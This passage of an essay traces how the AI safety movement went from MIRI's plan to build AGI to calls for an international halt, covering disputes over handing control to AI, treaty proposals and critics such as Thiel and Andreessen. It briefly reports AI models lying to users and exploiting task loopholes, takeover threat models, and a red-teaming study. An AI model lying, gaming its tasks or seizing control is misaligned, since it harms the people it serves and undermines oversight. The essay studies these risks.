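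Christiano, Amodei's first colleague on OpenAI's safety team, considered the company dangerous but gave a similar reason for joining its nonprofit's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

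Amodei has also called for the laboratories to slow down together. In late 2026 he offered a measure that Anthropic would take alone. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was appalled. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumed that six more generations of models would lead to dangerous capabilities, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in all.

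### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The early transhumanists often assumed that a superintelligence would end up making the important decisions. Under Yudkowsky's 2000 plan, for example, the machine would disarm the world before anyone outside the project knew it existed. In November 2026 the laboratories argued about that assumption in public.

Mills (2026), in the Axios news article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, compared this to self-driving cars. They argued that once machines are statistically better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing them control becomes irrational and perhaps unethical.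 Mills also described an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that presented Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

She supported this with Amodei's own statements. He had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think they should reward in people, perhaps using rules derived from human values. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

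Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reported that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its story.

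In his defence, he distinguishes between governing a society and completing a task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that more freedom for AI is often desirable, and will save many lives, in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, for example by limiting how far it can develop more powerful systems on its own.

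The distinction covers most of the remarks Mills collected, since driving an ambulance, for example, is not governing. It fits the passage about the economy less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government, though Amodei had offered that passage only as one possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

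People can also give up control one task at a time. In emails to Karnofsky in 2011, Tallinn warned that a very short program could turn a question-answering AI into one that acts, by asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. His example was a program that kept asking which messages to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered with his comparison to Google Maps, and wrote that connecting it to a car so that it could drive was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He underestimated the temptation, since companies now sell AI systems that act. The Straits Times reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September.

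Other companies presented themselves as defenders of human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans without changing their products. All of them had commercial reasons for what they said. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and its competitors stood to gain if people thought Anthropic wanted machines to rule.

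Dean Ball of OpenAI gave a more detailed account in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay he adapted from a Harvard lecture. He told his audience that the AI industry had largely accepted that machines would replace people as the main force in society, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people in the industry shared this expectation because they thought it inevitable, but he did not claim that they all thought it good.

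In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an engineer from one of the large laboratories in San Francisco. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he believed nobody could now stop superintelligence, saw no alternative, and was more afraid that everyone would die.

This engineer reasons much as Vinge did in 1993, when he also started from the belief that nobody could prevent the Singularity. The engineer's reasoning has much less in common with More's Extropian principles, which included self-direction and a deep distrust of central control. Opponents of a handover are closer to the Extropians on this question. Amodei still expresses the older hope for machines that cure diseases and prevent disasters.

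Commentators from the safety movement disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's safety policy, and he doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and thought other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. Williams also cited an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. That figure is Teslo's impression after living in San Francisco for only a few weeks.

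Mowshowitz thought the laboratories' denials did not address a bigger problem. Every alternative to a handover he knew of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, was either worse or too unstable to last. He believed most AI companies knew a handover was deeply unpopular and had no better plan. If he is right, a company that rejects both a handover and a halt is building superintelligent AI without knowing who will be in charge afterwards.

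### Whether the movement sped up AI

Wei Dai argues that the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. He adds that the plan made it very difficult for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and money. He also suspects that Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for building AI drew people away from work on raising human intelligence, though he admits he has no direct evidence.

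Steven Byrnes replied that Wei Dai was conflating the Institute's attempt to build an AI with Yudkowsky's habit of telling everyone how important and dangerous superintelligence would be. The Institute could have worked on an AI without giving talks or introducing anyone to investors, and vice versa. Byrnes doubted that the plan to build an AI had much effect. He said he would be surprised if Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had founded the company partly to beat MIRI. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail at building anything powerful, since DeepMind's research took a very different direction.

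Byrnes thought there was a good initial case that the publicity had brought superintelligence closer. But the publicity had also helped create the field of alignment, and he was inclined to think that people should hear about a danger to their lives. He pointed out that Wei Dai himself had asked the Institute in 2004 to put more effort into publicising the risk.

Byrnes noticed that the talk Legg is supposed to have heard fits neither category well. In 2000 Yudkowsky was urging people to build superintelligence quickly. If the talk led to DeepMind, the credit or blame belongs to that transhumanist campaign rather than to later warnings about safety.

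In this exchange, neither man discussed how fear of unsafe AI can add to the race to build AI, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. People with this fear started new laboratories because they did not trust the existing ones. Fortune's description of OpenAI as a counterweight and Semafor's account of why Amodei left it both fit this pattern. Each new laboratory then needed capable models of its own, and its rivals had one more competitor. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who thinks that whatever their original goal, "organizations converge to bringing it about faster". The effect of fear on the race is close to what Amodei warned of in 2011 when he spoke of setting off the bomb.

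But these laboratories might have arisen anyway, and several kinds of evidence would help to show it:

- **Founders' plans from before the contact.** Notes or letters showing that Hassabis or Legg already meant to build AGI would weaken the claim about DeepMind. The account that Wei Dai cites suggests the opposite for Legg.
- **Other investors.** If somebody else was ready to fund DeepMind in 2010, the introduction to Thiel mattered little. Altman's remark that few people then took AGI seriously suggests that such investors were scarce.
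- **Independent projects.** Laboratories that aimed at AGI without any link to these circles would show that the idea did not depend on them. Companies that started after OpenAI's success are poor evidence, because they may simply have followed it.
- **Where the methods came from.** Alexander credits deep learning, the technique behind current AI, to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. None of them needed the Institute to invent it.

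In the 2011 call, Tallinn said that Google was already working on AGI, three years before it bought DeepMind. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, as telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Google's project was therefore not isolated from the Institute's ideas, but it shows that a company with far more money than the Institute or DeepMind was already interested in AGI. It seems likely that somebody would have built large AI systems even without the people around the Institute. They probably affected who built them and when, but it is hard to say by how much.

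The movement could have greatly sped up the arrival of superintelligence without making people less safe. Suppose that research cuts the risk from superintelligence by a fixed percentage each year. If the movement halved the time before superintelligence arrives, it would have to roughly double that percentage to leave the final risk unchanged. With a starting risk of 50%, ten years of research at 1% a year and five years at 2% a year both leave a risk of about 45%. Five years at 10% a year would leave about 30%, and the movement would have done much more good than harm.

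So the answer depends on how much alignment research there would have been without the movement. If hardly anyone would have worked on the problem, the lost years would have produced little research. But if researchers like Legg were right that useful safety work needs real systems, much of it would have begun once those systems existed, even without earlier warnings. That would make the movement's early start less valuable and any loss of time for the later research more serious.

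## How MIRI and the Future of Life Institute came to call for a halt

MIRI kept looking for a way to make AGI safe while people who had debated its ideas were starting laboratories. In 2017 its staff still expected that somebody careful would have to build AGI. By January 2024 their main aim was an international agreement to stop anyone from building it.

### The 2017 research bet

Early in 2017, senior staff at MIRI concluded that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists their evidence. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and several leading laboratories now named AGI as their goal. Within a few months, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals at the board game Go to dominating the best. This had not taken a new conceptual breakthrough, which suggested that other abilities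 might also need fewer breakthroughs than expected. Staff changed their view only modestly, and still thought it quite likely that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

In December, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) explained how things could still go well, reasoning backwards from a good outcome:

1. People need a long, stable period to work out what future they want, because anyone who rushes to fix the future in place will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
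2. That period cannot begin until somebody ends the present danger, in which any project might build an AGI that destroys everyone.
3. Ending the danger will take some powerful new technology. The likeliest way to get it in time is to have an AGI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
4. A careful project must therefore build an aligned AGI with only the abilities those tasks require. It needs tight security, a commitment to the common good, a full understanding of how its system works, and a long enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety.
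5. AI developers must choose, early on, an approach that makes such understanding possible.

MIRI did not believe that any existing project met the conditions in step 4, and it aimed its own research at step 5. The plan was a cautious version of the one Yudkowsky wrote in 2000. In both plans, one project uses a machine to make the world safe before anyone else can destroy it.

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the new research in *2018 Update*. He was worried about gradient descent, the method behind most current AI, in which a computer adjusts a system's internal numbers in small steps until the system scores well. He compared it to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. A system trained to pursue one goal might likewise end up pursuing another, and its makers could not look inside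 it to check. MIRI therefore wanted to find a foundation for AI that was as widely useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start.

Soares admitted that the work would not soon produce a system that could sort pictures of cats, but wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to stall soon and that some hoped it would lead to ways of tackling all the basic problems of alignment. MIRI kept most of the results private, partly to avoid helping others build AGI sooner.

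In a footnote, Soares added that if humanity never built AGI and never realised its potential, this would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also implies this.

### Failure and pessimism, 2020 to 2022

Three years after the project began, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He left open whether the team had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He also thought the team was moving too slowly for the time left before AGI.

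The failure was new evidence about only one approach, tried by one small group. Outsiders could not examine most of the work, so they could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was right. MIRI's leaders had also been pessimistic for years about most of the approaches other researchers favoured.

In an online discussion with other researchers in late 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He was serious about the pessimism, though the title was a joke. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by another LessWrong writer, Yudkowsky thought that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise the "log odds" of survival.

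The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is therefore worth as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, although the second improvement would save about 170 times as many lives in expectation. This makes the log scale more useful for keeping up the morale of people who expect to fail than for choosing between plans. The LessWrong writer accepted the scale for the sake of argument but found the talk of dying with dignity demotivating.

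Most people who worked full-time on alignment were much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. MIRI did not call for a halt as soon as it became pessimistic about alignment. Until 2023, its leaders still had more hope in a technical solution than in an international ban, which they thought would be very hard to agree on and enforce.

### The Future of Life Institute and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, made the first widely noticed call for a pause. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, founded it in 2014 with the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the statistics doctoral student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn.

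Tallinn was the Future of Life Institute's clearest link to the transhumanist circles, since Yudkowsky had persuaded him of the danger of AI in 2009. Another link was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference co-founded by MIRI that covered regenerative medicine and brain-computer links as well as AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that the Summit played a key part in getting Tegmark interested and his institute started. If so, MIRI influenced Tegmark through an event where people also discussed longer lives and better brains, but that does not show that he shared those hopes.

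In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that recommended more research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial, but did not call for a halt. The signatories, who included Musk, Stephen Hawking and the founders of DeepMind, wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty. In 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced a list of principles for AI. One principle allowed for developing superintelligence, but only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity.

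In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories at the time, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They argued that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build systems nobody could understand or reliably control. GPT-4 was new evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people, but the claim about a race was a judgement about the companies' behaviour, which some of their leaders disputed.

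The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI laboratory, xAI, later that year.

### "Shut it all down"

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed the letter because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little. He respected those who had signed, and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing.

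Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but was willing to give up that exemption if it complicated matters. He also wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if this reduced the risk of large training runs. In 2000 he had advised Singularitarians to oppose laws against AI, and to evade them if they passed.

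MIRI adopted the aim of a halt that year. Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, gave the reasons in January, soon after he became chief executive. MIRI's hope of a technical solution had fallen, and its hope of political action had risen slightly. He pointed to three developments in 2023:

- **The models.** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, which made it more plausible that AGI needed few further discoveries. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.
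- **The public.** People outside the field took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week.
- **Scientists and politicians.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke out, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doomsday.

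All three were new evidence, but only the first was about AI itself. The other two showed that a ban had become more feasible, but had no bearing on whether anyone could solve alignment in time, which remained a matter of judgement. Bourgon wrote that efforts to bring about a halt seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later.

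One colleague dissented in a footnote. This person thought MIRI's strength was research, and expected to achieve more by persuading scientists and laboratory leaders than by hoping for strong regulation within three years.

In 2002 Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a hastily built superintelligence would do. He later changed his mind about who could prevent it from causing a disaster. He and MIRI still wanted superintelligence.

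### The book and the 2026 position

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by members of MIRI's governance team, gives similar reasoning. An AI's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of numbers set by training, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read from these numbers why the AI made a choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. AIs are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. The paper cites recent models that lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

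That misbehaviour is evidence that current training is unreliable, but it does not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. That claim depends on the older argument that most goals an AI could have are incompatible with human survival. Scher and colleagues argued that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI outperforms people at every task.

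On its website, MIRI now describes its past efforts as a failure. It says the only reasonable response to the danger is "to stop AI development altogether" until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Its proposed treaty is narrower. Abecassis, who helped draft it, describes the demand as a halt to "pushing the frontier of general AI capabilities".

### The 2025 statement and PauseAI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Few of them had any connection with transhumanism.

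The protest group PauseAI also began outside those circles. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in May 2023 and held its first demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. He had begun to worry about AI after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so PauseAI owes part of its argument to a transhumanist. Its demand is close to those of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so people can arrive at such a demand without wanting superintelligence or disliking technology.

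### What the proposals would stop

The proposals differ most in what they would stop and when they would end.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would stay allowed | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Other AI development | After at least six months |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs everywhere | Possibly AI trained only for biology | No stated date or test |
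| PauseAI, from 2023 | Training the most powerful general systems | Narrow AI, such as tools for diagnosing cancer | When people can build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | AI tools short of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Large training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | Existing AI, small models and many narrow uses | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

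The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify when a project becomes an attempt to build superintelligence. A laboratory could keep improving its models and insist that it was building only tools. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by limiting the computing power used in training, but that limit would also block many systems that are not dangerous.

The draft has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes in plain language. The draft measures training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² operations and let inspectors monitor it, and any run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, so the 10²⁴ limit is less than a tenth of what the 2023 letter would have allowed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, would also have exceeded the limit, at about 4 × 10²⁴.

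To enforce this, governments would move every large group of AI chips into monitored buildings. Owners could keep up to the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would need about two years at full speed to reach the illegal level.

A limit on computing alone would soon fail, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year. After four years, developers would need about 81 times less. A few months later, a training run small enough to go unreported could match one that is now large enough to be illegal. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say bans are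 usually not the best response to a dangerous technology, but they make an exception for superintelligence.

Under the 2025 draft treaty, people could go on using existing AI, and developers could work on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation. This assumes that existing systems cannot do much AI research. The drafters warn that once AI systems can, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how developers train them. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty signed now might have to restrict more than the 2025 draft does, although writing code is only part of AI research.

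The drafters concede that a halt would deprive the world of useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets, and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They expect a greater danger of tyranny if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, because a handful of people might then control it.

### How a halt could end

Under Article XV, the agreement would last indefinitely. Under Article XIV, a conference would review it every three years, but only an Executive Council could amend it, and only by consensus. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. Other countries could recommend changes, but the Council could ignore them.

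A country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a phrase that also appears in nuclear treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Even after it withdrew, other countries could respond to any attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

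The articles on review and withdrawal contain no test for when superintelligence has become safe enough to build. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in the accompanying report:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
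- An internationally monitored project exists that would develop AI with due caution.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The drafters leave the details open and think the halt might last for decades. In practice, the US and Chinese governments would decide. A technical body could propose higher training limits, so the restrictions might loosen in stages, but either government could veto the change.

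Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, studied how such a halt could end. His *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly had rules for a country that wants to leave early.

Finke expects that companies would try to satisfy the letter of any condition for lifting the halt, whether or not the danger had passed, and that others might work to keep the halt in place after AI had become safe. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, for example, somebody could cause an accident on purpose.

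A council of experts could judge alignment, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter and how much risk to accept. A practical test would be easier to check, though passing it might prove little. Finke describes a study by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

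He recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the countries still disagreed about the conditions, they could agree to extend the halt by two years or let it end. Countries could withdraw with four months' notice.

The two plans differ most in what happens if governments cannot agree. Under Finke's plan, governments must agree to extend the halt, so a deadlock would apparently end it. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock between the United States and China would continue the halt, even if one of them had good evidence that superintelligence was safe. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk but fear it would be too short. Anyone who fears a permanent ban, as Bostrom does, has reason to prefer Finke's rule, while expecting alignment to take decades is a reason to prefer MIRI's.

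The 2025 statement's condition of scientific consensus could be met, but its meaning is unsettled. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts surveyed now would give contradictory answers, though he thinks their views will converge as the risks become clearer. If consensus means near unanimity, a small group of pessimists could block superintelligence for ever. If a majority is enough, somebody must still decide how small a risk counts as safe. In the 2023 survey, 62% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, but many of them would presumably not call a 5% chance safe.

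Public buy-in is easier to measure, by a poll or a referendum, but the statement does not specify the method, the majority required or which countries' people would count. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, another draft, would allow human-level AI once "the international community is confident" that people can control it, but it also does not specify how to measure that confidence.

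### Superintelligence after human enhancement

MIRI's plan for a halt, as Scher and colleagues outline it, has six stages. The last two are solving the problems that stand in the way of superintelligence and then building it safely. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, but he admitted that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to go ahead.

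To get around this difficulty, Soares proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on raising human intelligence or on whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. Bourgon thought this would be much less risky and that it would be much clearer whether it had worked. Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that people at their present level of ability should leave the task of aligning a superintelligence to enhanced successors. In 2004, Wei Dai had urged the Singularity Institute to proceed in a similar order.

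Two of the best-known advocates of a halt therefore want to use human enhancement, one of transhumanism's oldest ambitions, to end it. This makes their condition for ending the halt harder to meet than the one on MIRI's website, because if unenhanced people cannot solve alignment, the halt must last until enhanced people have solved it.

Readers of Bourgon's update disagreed about whether this could work. One thought that brain emulation was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so the halt had to come first. Another feared that even the kindest person, copied into a computer and made superintelligent, might accidentally destroy everyone else. A third suggested copying many people and enhancing them slowly, so that none became much more powerful than the rest.

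Another supporter of MIRI's new strategy rejected enhancement altogether and wanted people to accept that they are mortal animals and to "rationally stagnate our technology". Someone replied that a moratorium on AGI could leave room for rapid progress on life extension and space settlement. The call for a halt has attracted people who oppose technological progress in general, but MIRI's leaders do not oppose it.

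The Future of Life Institute is less clearly committed to eventually building superintelligence. Its 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, but Finke cites a 2023 paper by Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, as an example of the view that people should never develop AI beyond certain levels of capability.

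## The charge that AI safety opposes progress, and the reply from its origins

MIRI's leaders say they want superintelligence eventually, but the halt they propose might last for decades, and critics call this hostility to progress. One of the best-known critics, Peter Thiel, used to give MIRI money. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he became a donor and "enthusiastic endorser" of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, under Tyler Emerson, who ran it from 2004 to 2009. The Institute started the Singularity Summit in the same period. Thiel also paid for research on ageing, and in 2013 he spoke at the first summit on effective altruism, according to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). Effective altruists use evidence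 and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of them now work on the dangers of AI.

In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition takes over the world shortly before it ends. According to Gizmodo, which drew on recordings, he said in the first lecture that an Antichrist of the 17th or 18th century would have been an evil scientist, but that in the 21st century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all ...", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they argue for world government to stop science, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025).

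Thiel has since developed the idea in essays for the religious journal *First Things*. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel thinks the legionnaires are naive people who do not know whom they serve and are helping to build institutions that a tyrant could later use. Yudkowsky replied to the lectures that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations do not consider Thiel's view compatible with conventional belief. His reply, reprinted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, addresses the theology but not the political argument.

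### When and why Thiel broke with the field

Thiel had explained his change of mind at the Oxford Union in January 2023. In the transcript in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he recalls that in about 2003 people still told a hopeful story in which AI was somewhat dangerous but could be made friendly with hard work. He remembers the Institute as "accelerationist" then. When he got back in touch with people there in about 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and he felt that the group had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp" and gone from transhumanism to something Luddite. He took Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 as confirmation.

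Thiel is right about the direction of the change, but his dates do not fit the record well. Yudkowsky says he decided against haste in late 2002, before Thiel became a donor. In 2015 MIRI still hoped that somebody careful would build AGI, and it did not make a halt its goal until 2023. Thiel may have noticed a change of mood, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and worry about AI was becoming respectable. The 2022 post is weak evidence of Luddism, because in the passage Thiel read to his audience, Yudkowsky is predicting that humanity will fail to solve the technical problem of alignment, not objecting to technology.

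Thiel's account also matters because he was there early on and remembers the field as supporting technology.

### Thiel's argument without the theology

Much of Thiel's case does not depend on the Bible. He has made it in pieces over several years, and together they run roughly like this:

1. Outside computing, technological progress has slowed since about 1970.
2. Fear was one of the causes. After physicists at Los Alamos built weapons that could end civilisation, governments and the public slowly came to restrain science in general.
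3. A society without growth falls apart, because its budgets, its institutions and its middle class all assume growth.
4. AI is the only large source of growth left.
5. People who warn of extinction ask for worldwide controls on AI, which only something close to a world government could enforce.
6. The controls are therefore a greater danger than AI.

Thiel gave the first, third and fourth steps in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, which New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes at length. He told Douthat that he would also like people to go to Mars and cure dementia, but "If all we have is A.I., I will take it." He gave the second step in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025). In a passage quoted by Arc, he says that talk of existential risk pushes society towards stagnation and distracts people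 from it.

Thiel's own history of nuclear power counts against the fifth step. He told the podcast host Joe Rogan in August 2024 that the turning point came in the 1970s, when India's nuclear bomb showed how easily a country could get from reactors to weapons. He thinks governments then had two unattractive choices, which were to allow reactors in some countries and forbid them in others, or to create an effective world authority. He says they compromised by regulating new plants until nobody could afford to build them. If that is right, governments restrained a dangerous technology for fifty years without a world government, though he thinks the sacrifice was much too great.

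Thiel has some grounds for linking Bostrom with world government. Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" calls for effective global governance, in a passage the host reads to Thiel in an interview transcribed by the Singju Post. Thiel answers that the old slogan "one world or none" and the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon are somehow the same. But since 2002 Bostrom has counted a world government that stops technological progress among the existential catastrophes, so he and Thiel share that worry.

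Yudkowsky fits the description better, because he wants a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Even so, "all science" is wrong, since the draft treaty from MIRI's staff would restrict research on AI and AI chips but not in other fields.

### Andreessen, the accelerationists and the US government

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge in two essays in 2023. In "Why AI Will Save the World", he described AI as mathematics and code that people own and control. He argued that it has no wants, so anyone who expects it to decide to kill people is making a category error. He divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit, naming them after two groups that gained from Prohibition. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a few months later, he wrote that a campaign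 against technology had run for sixty years under various names, including "existential risk". He also wrote that if people prevent an AI from existing, the deaths it would have averted are "a form of murder". Goertzel had made the same point in 2010 in his remark about his grandmother.

Andreessen's point about wants does not meet the argument he is attacking. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine is dangerous without having any feelings about paperclips.

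Andreessen's allies include the effective accelerationists, or e/acc. *P(doom)*, an opinion article in the student newspaper *Felix* (Mathur, 2026), describes their movement as a direct rejection of effective altruists' warnings. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and a few other writers set out its principles online in 2022. They held that the universe favours the growth of intelligence, that people should help this along, and that they owed no special loyalty to biological minds. Yudkowsky held similar beliefs in 1996.

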